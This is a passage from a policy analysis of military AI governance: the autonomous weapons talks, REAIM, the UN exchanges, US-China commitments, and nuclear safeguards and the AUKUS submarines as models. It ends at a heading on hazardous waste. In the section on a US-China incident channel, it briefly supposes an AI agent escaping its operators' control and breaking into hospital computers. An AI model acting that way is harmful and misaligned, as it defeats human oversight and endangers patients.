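These are committee votes, and the full Assembly normally votes again in December. The five votes against in October 2026 came from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). China abstained. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution.

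Support has stayed almost level while the requests have become more demanding. But the 2026 resolution calls for an "instrument", the same flexible word the Geneva mandate uses. A government that wants only a voluntary code could vote for the resolution, so the 163 votes do not show that 163 states want a binding treaty.

The New York discussions include states that have not joined the CCW. They can also cover more than armed conflict, which is the CCW's subject. Police use of autonomous weapons, for example, fits more easily into the Assembly's work, which includes human rights.

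### How each forum puts pressure on the other

Governments that want a treaty use the votes in New York to isolate its opponents in Geneva. They can also threaten to move the negotiations to the General Assembly or to a group of willing states. Moving to the General Assembly worked for the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference in March 2013, and a few days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

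Opponents use the talks in Geneva to argue against starting any others. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject elsewhere would be "counterproductive". The new mandate gives Russia a good reason to repeat this until 2028, since it is hard to argue that the CCW can achieve nothing more while its experts are still drafting.

Some supporters of a treaty are also reluctant to leave the CCW. South Africa wants negotiations but warned that splitting the discussion among several forums could deepen divisions. India and South Korea, which have not pressed for a treaty, made similar points. The 2026 resolution reflects this caution by asking the CCW to negotiate rather than starting negotiations in New York.

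Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to discuss a new protocol. A single state could not stop the conference, but it might still be able to block the result. Article 8 requires the "full participation" of the states that attend, and Russia would no doubt insist that this means consensus.

The threat to leave would give Russia and the United States little reason to offer concessions in Geneva if they could ignore a treaty that does not bind them. Two earlier treaties provide some evidence on whether they could.

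### Landmines and cluster munitions

In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines, and they finished it in less than a year. The treaty opened for signature in December 1997, and more than 160 states are now parties. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

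Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. The CCW's parties failed to agree on a mandate for a ban in 2006, and Norway started separate talks in Oslo a few months later. These led to a treaty in 2008. It has about 110 parties, but the main military powers have again not joined.

The CCW kept working on cluster munitions after that, and in 2011 the United States and others proposed a protocol to ban only those made before 1980. About 50 states objected because it would have made newer cluster munitions look acceptable, and the talks collapsed. Supporters of a strict treaty can therefore also use the consensus rule to block a weak one. Austria or Mexico could do so if the expert group produces a weak text on autonomous weapons in 2028.

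Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" on autonomous weapons, modelled on these two treaties. Rauf expects any such decision to depend on the results in Geneva by 2028 and on how determined the treaty's supporters are.

### Do the treaties affect states that stay out?

The best evidence that they do comes from production and trade. About 40 countries have stopped making anti-personnel mines, including four outside the treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States), and open trade between governments has almost ended. The American military has hardly used these mines since the 1991 Gulf War. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped production in 2016, citing falling orders and political obstacles to foreign sales.

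The treaties only partly explain this restraint. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the ban, and has since mostly fought wars in which it had little need for them. A better test of the treaties is what states do when a weapon seems very useful to them.

The record in such cases is much worse. Russia has laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine and has used cluster munitions since the start of its full-scale invasion. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would withdraw from the mine treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster munition treaty. In a July 2026 draft, the parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) acknowledge "new transfers and use" of these weapons.

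But weaker rules that include the military powers have not worked better in Ukraine. Russia is a party to the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which restricts where and how armies may lay them.

Autonomous weapons will probably be harder to stigmatise than mines. Drones already cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, according to the American defence secretary. People still control most of them, but armies have strong reasons to automate more. Violations would also be harder to prove, because a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing its appearance.

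A strict treaty could still affect suppliers. The cluster munition treaty forbids its parties to help anyone do what it bans, and a similar clause on autonomous weapons could stop companies in member states from selling targeting software to armies outside the treaty. The effect would depend on which suppliers' home countries joined. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips.

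### A strict treaty or a wider one

Suppose that, without a treaty, autonomous weapons would kill 1,000 civilians a year by mistake, and that states outside a strict treaty would cause 900 of these deaths. If the strict treaty prevented 80% of the other 100, it would save 80 people. A weak text that bound every state but prevented only 10% of all the deaths would save 100. But if the strict treaty also led states outside it to cause 3% fewer deaths, it would save another 27 people, or 107 in total.

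The numbers are invented, but they show that when most of the weapons belong to states that will not join, even a slight change in those states' behaviour can decide which approach saves more lives. Judging by the history of mines, such a change is plausible in peacetime but doubtful in a major war, when most of the deaths would occur. The 10% assumed for a weak text may also be too optimistic, since its rules would mostly repeat existing law.

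States can join both a modest agreement and a stricter one. Many countries belong both to the CCW's protocol on mines and to the treaty that bans them, so the protocol sets a minimum and the ban adds a stricter rule for states that accept it. Rules on autonomous weapons could work the same way if the text from Geneva, like Article 22 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, explicitly let states adopt stricter rules. Supporters of a ban would then have less reason to block a modest text in 2028, and they could start negotiating a stricter one without waiting for Russia's consent.

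## Military AI beyond autonomous weapons: summits, UN exchanges and US-China commitments

The text diplomats are writing in Geneva will cover only weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Armies also use AI to analyse intelligence, recommend targets, plan operations and detect incoming missiles, while people take the final decisions. No treaty deals specifically with these uses. Governments have discussed them at summits since 2023 and at the UN since 2026, and the United States and China have made separate promises to each other. All these commitments are voluntary, and most leave their main terms undefined.

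### AI that advises commanders

A *decision support system* analyses information and suggests what a commander could do. One example is the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Other systems recommend whole courses of action, such as where to move troops.

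If software proposes a building as a target and an officer approves the strike, the attack falls outside the Geneva group's description of autonomous weapons, even if the officer never questions the software.

How well an officer's approval prevents mistaken strikes depends partly on how long the officer has to check each target. Suppose one officer works ten hours a day and the targeting software is wrong about 5% of its recommendations. With 100 recommendations a day, the officer has six minutes for each and might catch 90% of the five mistakes, so the army would attack a wrong target about once every two days. With 1,000 recommendations a day, the officer has 36 seconds for each and might catch only half of the 50 mistakes, so the army would attack 25 wrong targets a day even though a human approved every strike.

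In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender suggested in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the report and said that its analysts check targets independently.

The same kind of software can also protect civilians, for example by warning an officer that a target is next to a school. Its effect on civilians depends largely on whether an army uses the time the software saves to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them.

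*Command and control* is the system through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to their forces. For nuclear weapons, satellites and radars scan for missiles, officers assess the data, and a leader may have only minutes to decide whether to respond. AI could take over part of this work without launching a weapon.

A promise that humans will make the final decision therefore covers only one step. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm. If an AI system had assessed the data and confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the decision, but based it on a false report.

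### REAIM and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. It wanted to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Every state could take part except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine.

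Each summit produced a voluntary text. The United States also wrote a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it first presented at the summit in The Hague.

| Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 version | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
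| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

The text from The Hague was a short call to action that stressed that humans remain responsible for the use of military AI and invited governments to write national policies. The Seoul text was more detailed and called on governments to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing or carrying out decisions about nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers the work of people such as Petrov, who assess a warning before it reaches a leader.

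The text from A Coruña set out 20 principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and operator training. Of the 85 governments at the summit, 50 had not endorsed the text when the summit closed. The United States refused because the Trump administration is much less favourable to such texts than its predecessor. Some other governments may have hesitated because the commitments, though still voluntary, had become more concrete.

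The Political Declaration is closer to a set of instructions for a defence ministry. Under it, governments should review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems for their intended purpose and make it possible to switch them off if they behave unexpectedly. The first version also had a sentence on nuclear weapons much like the one in the Seoul text, but the United States dropped it from the version that other states endorsed.

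Just Security reports that the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, despite considerable support for it among American allies. Governments that endorsed the declaration can still follow it, but the American military was the most important one it covered, and the other endorsers have lost the main organiser of their meetings.

In June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, though some participants had expected A Coruña to be the last. Just Security suggests that the Nairobi summit could give countries in the global South better access to the companies that develop military AI. That access would help governments that buy such systems and have few experts to assess them. It would do less to restrain the countries that build them. None of the texts provides a way to check whether a government has kept its promises.

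### The UN exchanges

The UN General Assembly took up military AI in December 2024, when it adopted resolution 79/239 and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. The next year, in resolution 80/58, it called for three days of informal exchanges on that report. The United States voted for the first resolution and against the second, arguing that letting the UN determine the future of AI would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. Russia voted against both, and China voted for the second.

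The exchanges, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole, separate from the talks on autonomous weapons and from the UN's civilian dialogue on AI. The 13 sessions covered subjects including nuclear weapons, cyber operations and the gap in capabilities between advanced military powers and other states. The United States did not attend. Israel and most of the large technology companies in the field did not actively participate either, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta.

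According to Klare, many participants warned that AI speeds up decisions in combat and leaves less time for human judgement. This could cause more civilian deaths and make a conflict escalate by accident. They discussed possible responses, from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but agreed only that they should keep talking.

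A ban on AI in targeting would be very hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether an officer found a target on a map or in a list ranked by software. A voluntary pledge about decisions to kill would be easier for states to accept but would probably change little, since an army can argue that its software only advises and its officers decide.

Russia attended and submitted a paper. In it, Russia opposed binding measures but accepted a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. Russia also called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on others. About 60 states is not a very narrow group, but only 35, or 18% of the UN's membership, endorsed the latest text, so Russia's claim that the group is narrow has become somewhat stronger.

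Russia prefers the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every UN member and also works by consensus. Just Security calls this proposal perhaps mischievous. The Commission could not hold its formal 2026 session because the United States objected to an agenda item on emerging technologies.

China supported a new UN process and used the American absence to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. China gives up little by taking this position for now, because no government has proposed a specific text. According to Just Security, China is likely to be cautious about any rule that would limit its own military advantages.

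### Is there a UN working group?

Most governments at the exchanges wanted a permanent UN process. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which all UN members can join. Several suggested that it focus on a few subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Confidence-building measures are steps that reduce mistrust, such as telling other states about military exercises in advance.

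The General Assembly does not seem to have created such a group by early December 2026. The timing made a decision difficult, because the Assembly's disarmament committee met in October and the CCW's parties did not decide the future of the talks on autonomous weapons until November. A new group launched in October could have duplicated those talks. Some governments were also tired of UN working groups after recent ones on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space.

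The November decision removed one reason to wait, because the CCW's expert group will work on autonomous weapons until 2028 and a new group could concentrate on decision support and command and control instead.

Voting rules would be the next difficulty. The United States and Russia might be more willing to join if the group worked by consensus, as Just Security suggests, because they could then block anything they found unacceptable. Consensus can weaken a text considerably, as the weapons talks show, but it is less of a problem for modest practical measures. A UN working group on cyber security, also working by consensus, agreed to create a directory of officials whom governments can contact after a serious cyber incident. The directory opened in 2024, and a similar one for military AI could help countries that have no direct line to Washington or Beijing.

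American participation seems very unlikely under the current administration. Just Security argues that a process is universal if every state can take part, even if some choose not to. This is a fair answer to the charge that the process would be illegitimate, but it does not make the process effective, because the United States is one of the most active users of AI in targeting.

### The human rights objection

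Joris and colleagues, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, object to treating military AI as a special case. Companies build civilian and military systems with the same general-purpose models, data and cloud services. Yet the official sessions in Geneva mostly concerned the laws of war, with little attention to human rights law or the companies.

The argument is strongest for data. Suppose an army secretly collects facial images and phone locations of a million people in peacetime, and uses them to train software that picks out suspected fighters. The laws of war would govern an attack based on this software, but they contain few rules on collecting the data years earlier. Human rights law also covers the collection, and requires it to be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

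Joris and colleagues also want military rules to build on principles states have already accepted for AI in general. They cite the Council of Europe's treaty, the EU's AI Act and General Assembly resolution 78/265, which calls on states not to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law.

This part of the argument is weaker because the treaty and the Act both exclude military uses, and resolution 78/265 covers only the "non-military domain". A government can therefore reply that it never accepted these principles for its armed forces.

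Human rights treaties are a better foundation because they have no general exclusion for military AI, and most delegations in Geneva agreed that human rights law applies to it. A working group could ask each government how it protects privacy when its army collects training data, without first agreeing on new principles.

The problem has partly institutional causes. The UN's disarmament office organised the exchanges, and most of the invited experts specialised in the laws of war. Inviting privacy regulators and the officials who buy software for the armed forces as well would be a fairly easy way to widen the discussion.

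### The UN institute's centre

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament institute, opened a permanent Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva on 17 June 2026, the last day of the exchanges. The centre combines research, training and discussions among governments, companies and outside experts.

ABC News reports that Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, says the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all helped to fund the institute. The American contribution is striking because the US government had rejected the UN's process and stayed away from the exchanges. Governments can more easily accept an institute that studies a problem than a meeting that might tell them what to do.

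In October the centre was due to open a global forum for governments, industry and researchers. Geiss was vague about what it would do. The forum is UNIDIR's own project, not a General Assembly working group, so governments have not asked it to negotiate anything. Along with its guidelines for companies, the institute is starting work on armed groups' misuse of AI. It says these groups already use the technology for planning and logistics.

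Funding from five rival powers could help the centre gain access to officials on all sides, but it could also make the centre reluctant to criticise any of its funders. The centre will probably be most useful for preparing groundwork for later agreement between governments, such as common definitions, and for explaining the technology to smaller delegations.

### What the United States and China have promised

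The United States and China have also addressed some of these problems with each other. Their leaders agreed in 2024 on human control over nuclear decisions, and in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents. According to the American government, they also agreed in November 2026 on human involvement in military decisions.

| Date and place | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
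| September 2026, Washington | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in any military decision, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" | AI should remain under human control |

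The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi was a significant step, because China had usually been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces with the United States. But it is narrower than the Seoul text, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the work that informs that decision, so either country could let AI assess missile warnings without breaking its promise.

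The September texts differ mainly in terminology. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and the Chinese government's English text kept "AI". The difference matters little if both governments mean the same technology, but it could cause confusion if American officials later used "super intelligence" in its older sense, for systems far more capable than people.

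The Shenzhen commitment is the most relevant to ordinary warfare and the least well documented. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described it in a television interview on 20 November. The two governments do not seem to have published a joint text. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His words are compatible with Bessent's account but more general.

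Bessent also described the promise in two ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower. Some warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a separate human decision for each shot. Such guns would break a strict version of the first rule but not the second, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major action.

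The word "involved" is just as unclear. If a general orders an attack in the morning and 500 drones then choose their own targets all day, the general could claim to have kept the promise because a human was involved in launching the operation. To rule this out, the two governments would have to specify which decisions need a human, how much that person must know and whether they must have time to refuse. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

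As Bessent described it, the promise would therefore prohibit very little that armies do today. It could still be a useful political starting point, because leaders who have publicly accepted human involvement will find it harder to argue against defining what that involvement means. American and Chinese officers could begin with an easy case, such as whether AI may order the first strike in a war.

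### A channel for all AI incidents

The channel the two countries agreed on in September is not limited to military AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a brief report from the Chinese state news agency, describes it simply as a channel for AI-related incidents. American and Chinese officials were still developing it in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), it would cover serious incidents involving either country's advanced models, and the governments also plan to exchange advice on testing such models.

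The history of the talks supports the same conclusion. The two presidents agreed on a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September talks as part of consultations on trade and the economy. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also lists the AI channel separately from an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

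In a typical case for the AI channel, a Chinese company's AI agent might escape its operators' control and break into American hospitals' computers. No soldier would be involved, but American officials might suspect a deliberate attack by the Chinese government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, and technical information could help the hospitals stop the agent.

It is less clear which channel the two governments would use if an AI-controlled Chinese patrol boat rammed an American warship. The incident could be handled through the new channel because it involves AI, but it is also a military crisis, for which officers have their own lines of communication. If both were used, the governments could give different explanations through each. The published texts do not specify which channel to use first, what counts as an incident, who must answer or how quickly a government must report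 one.

A government may also decide not to use the channel. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI incident would give a government another reason to stay silent, because an honest report could reveal a weakness in its best models. The country that suffered the damage would be even more tempted to make public accusations if it could not tell whether the incident was an accident.

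Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the US and China need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency happens. Regular exercises would help build that habit. For example, officials could rehearse an invented incident twice a year and check whether the person who answers can reach the right engineers.

Talks also give each country information about the other. Former American officials told the *South China Morning Post* that such talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China presumably sees the same advantage, so both governments have a reason to attend even when they distrust each other, but also to say as little as possible about their own systems.

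### A deal between two powers or a process for all

A major practical advantage of a bilateral deal is that the United States will take part. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that his government opposed global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But on the same day he described guardrails agreed with Xi as good. Two governments can also settle details faster than 193 can, and share technical information that neither would reveal in a UN meeting.

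For nuclear weapons, however, a commitment between only the United States and China covers too few countries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that there were about 9,600 warheads in military stockpiles in January 2025. The United States had 3,700 and China 600, together about 45% of the total. Russia had another 4,300, so including it would raise the share to about 90%.

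Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin could have extended the 2024 US-Chinese statement on human control to Russia when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) does not list AI among the declaration's subjects. Including the 2024 statement would have constrained the three leaders little, unless one of them plans to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

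Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the declaration's best-known sentence in 1985, and Britain, France and China joined the United States and Russia in repeating it in January 2022. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions could spread from two powers to others in a similar way, and perhaps faster, because Britain and France have already made it.

Decision support is a different problem because many more countries can buy or build it. Armies have used AI in the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. A US-China deal would bind only one of the governments fighting in those wars, the United States. It would not affect how Israel, Ukraine or Russia selects targets, and the people most at risk from mistakes would have no part in writing the rules.

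Smaller countries have reason to worry about what large powers agree on without them. The Shenzhen declaration also called for protecting state officials from international courts, more than three years after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Reuters: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." The leading users of military AI could similarly favor themselves if they write the rules for it.

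An open process can produce rules for more of these countries, and governments outside the great powers can raise subjects such as surveillance data and civilian deaths. But if the United States stays away and Russia accepts only decisions made by consensus, a working group may spend years on a text that the most capable armies ignore.

Dividing the work between them makes sense. The United States and China are well placed to set up an incident channel, agree on what "involved" means and bring Russia into a commitment on nuclear decisions. A UN working group could take up the testing of decision support systems, the time officers have to check AI recommendations, and the records armies keep of those recommendations. These subjects matter to every country that buys such software, and countries can make progress on them without American consent.

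The two efforts would work better together if the United States and China published their definitions and allowed other states to adopt them. So far they have published only short summaries of what they agreed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. They could at least put the Shenzhen promise in writing there.

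## Nuclear energy and hazardous waste: two older layered systems

None of the international promises about military AI lets outsiders check whether a government keeps them. Inspectors have checked how governments use nuclear energy for more than half a century, under treaties that combine a global minimum, stricter regional rules and an exception for some military uses. The rules on hazardous waste have similar layers but much weaker enforcement.

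### The nuclear minimum

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates from 1968 and has about 190 parties. It sets different rules for the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which count as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines these as states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons but keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Every party promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

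Under Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The agency calls these checks *safeguards*. Each state signs its own agreement, based on the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972).

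The basic method is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 518 kg and their measurements could be off by 4 kg, the difference is within the margin of error. If they find 490 kg, the plant has to explain what happened to the other 30 kg. The agency assumes that about 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, could be enough for a bomb.

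Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Inspectors still need a government's cooperation. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has had no access to the key sites since the bombing and does not know what happened to the stockpile (nuclear-news, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The agency's board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, but the Council does not have to act.

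The minimum is also unequal. According to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear-weapon states objected in 1967 to a rule requiring inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. They feared their nuclear industries would bear costs that American competitors escaped. The United States later voluntarily accepted inspections of many of its civilian sites under an agreement that took effect in 1980.

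India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, so even this minimum is missing some of the countries that matter most.

### Stricter regions

Article VII of the NPT protects the right of any group of states to keep nuclear weapons out of their territories. Latin American governments had already agreed to do this in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean now belong to it, and four other regions have similar treaties.

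Tlatelolco is stricter than the NPT about hosting other countries' nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, Germany may not own or control nuclear weapons, but American bombs can stay on German soil under American control. Mexico could not accept the same arrangement, because Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from its members' territory whoever owns them. The treaty requires each member to make a safeguards agreement with the IAEA instead of creating a second set of nuclear inspectors.

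A protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco also commits the five recognised nuclear-weapon states not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. All five have ratified it, although some added their own interpretations. A Latin American or West African treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar protocol for outside powers. But those powers would have to agree, and by 2025 none of the five had ratified the equivalent protocol for Southeast Asia.

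### Two inspectorates in Europe

Europe has a second set of inspectors under the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which dates from 1957. Euratom lets the European Commission check that companies use civilian nuclear material as they have declared. This covers French power stations too, although the NPT does not require France to accept inspections. The Commission can penalise a company directly, and in serious cases take away its nuclear material, whereas the IAEA has to deal with governments. Like the EU's AI Act, Euratom's inspection rules leave out defence.

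Euratom and the IAEA took years to resolve the overlap between them. The European Commission (1979) referred to "lengthy and difficult discussions" between the two bodies. The Commission used a new text for Britain, which had nuclear weapons, but expected inspections there to work much as they did in other member states. In 1992 Euratom and the IAEA agreed to share equipment and more of the routine work.

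The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to use a state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication, but the agency must still make independent measurements. An international AI body could treat the EU's AI Office the same way, accepting its test results but repeating some of the tests itself.

### Withdrawing material for military use

The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, so a country without nuclear weapons may have a submarine reactor. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, explains that the negotiators of the model agreement therefore included a procedure for non-explosive military uses in paragraph 14, which is usually Article 14 in a country's own agreement.

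A government that wants to withdraw material from inspection must meet several conditions:

- It tells the agency about the activity and confirms that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes.
- It promises not to use the material for nuclear weapons during the withdrawal.
- It agrees with the agency on the period or circumstances of the withdrawal, as far as possible.
- It keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material.
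- It accepts normal inspections again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to approve or reject a country's military use of nuclear material, and no right to learn military secrets. But it knows how much material has left the civilian system. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, an army can take over a civilian AI system without telling any regulator.

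### Australia's submarines

No country had completed an Article 14 arrangement by May 2025, according to the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025), in which China summarised a workshop it held on the subject. Australia is trying to be the first. Under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones.

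The new submarines will use weapons-grade uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *AUKUS Plans Announced*. Outside experts estimate that an American submarine reactor holds about half a tonne of it, enough for nearly 20 bombs. The reactor can run for about 33 years without refuelling. Inspectors cannot visit a submarine whose position is secret, and it is not practical to open a sealed reactor to measure the uranium. The agency could know how much uranium went in, but might have to wait decades to measure what was left.

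The three countries tried to reduce the risk through the *Agreement among the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (FCDO, 2024). Australia will receive the fuel inside complete, welded reactor units, and only after it has an Article 14 arrangement. If it seriously breaches its non-proliferation obligations, the suppliers can demand the material back. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, adds that using the fuel in weapons would require further chemical processing in facilities that Australia does not have and will not seek.

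These measures make secret diversion difficult. The European Leadership Network's *The non-proliferation considerations of nuclear-powered submarines* also points out that other checks replace the routine ones, so the agency still has some oversight of the material.

Acton (2021), in *Why the AUKUS Submarine Deal Is Bad for Nonproliferation*, worries that other countries could follow Australia's example. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors. If it withdrew uranium from safeguards for that purpose, governments that had accepted Australia's withdrawal would find it harder to punish Iran's. Acton thinks a weaker international reaction would make withdrawal more attractive to a country that secretly wanted a bomb.

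He proposed that Britain and the United States set conditions for all such programmes. The 2024 agreement and Australia's existing commitments meet some of those conditions.

| Condition proposed by Acton | Australia's position |
|---|---|
| An Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access | Met |
| Reactor fuel made by a nuclear-weapon state | Met |
| No enrichment or reprocessing at home | Partly met: the ban covers naval fuel and transferred material |
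| Low-enriched fuel, which cannot go directly into a bomb | Not met |
| Full inspection of used fuel once it leaves the reactor | Depends on the Article 14 arrangement |

Acton's argument has become stronger now that South Korea is following Australia. It formally asked for talks on an Article 14 arrangement in 2026 and hopes to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?*, 이 (2026) reports that South Korean officials say the IAEA's first report on the project, in November, expressed satisfaction with their cooperation.

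Another of Acton's conditions would rule South Korea out until late 2029, which is still well before the planned launch. He would require 25 years without a special IAEA report on a country's compliance, and the agency issued one on South Korea in 2004, after scientists there admitted to undeclared experiments. A strict general rule can therefore delay a US ally as well as an adversary, which may be why the three AUKUS governments have not adopted Acton's list.

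On 18 November 2026, China's ambassador, Li Song, told the IAEA's board that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's submarine fuel, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. The AUKUS governments make the same argument about Australia in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), and warn that political interference would weaken the agency's independence. They accept that the board will receive Australia's arrangement for "appropriate action", but it is unclear from that phrase whether the board can reject it.

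China has an obvious interest in delaying its rivals' submarines, but its question is fair, because Paragraph 14 requires the agreement of "the Agency" without specifying whether that means its staff or its board. Some participants at China's workshop noted that the agency's glossary once stated that the board must approve an arrangement in advance, but since 2022 has mentioned only that the staff will report it to the board. The first arrangement will probably influence later ones, so other countries have good reason to want a say. They can discuss matters such as how often inspectors should check a seal without seeing secret reactor designs.

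The talks with Australia were still under way in June 2026 and included how to account for material at the new facilities, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). By November the board had separate agenda items for Australia, South Korea and Brazil. Brazil is a party to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, so even a region with stricter rules on nuclear weapons can have the same problem with submarines.

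### Hazardous waste: consent or a ban

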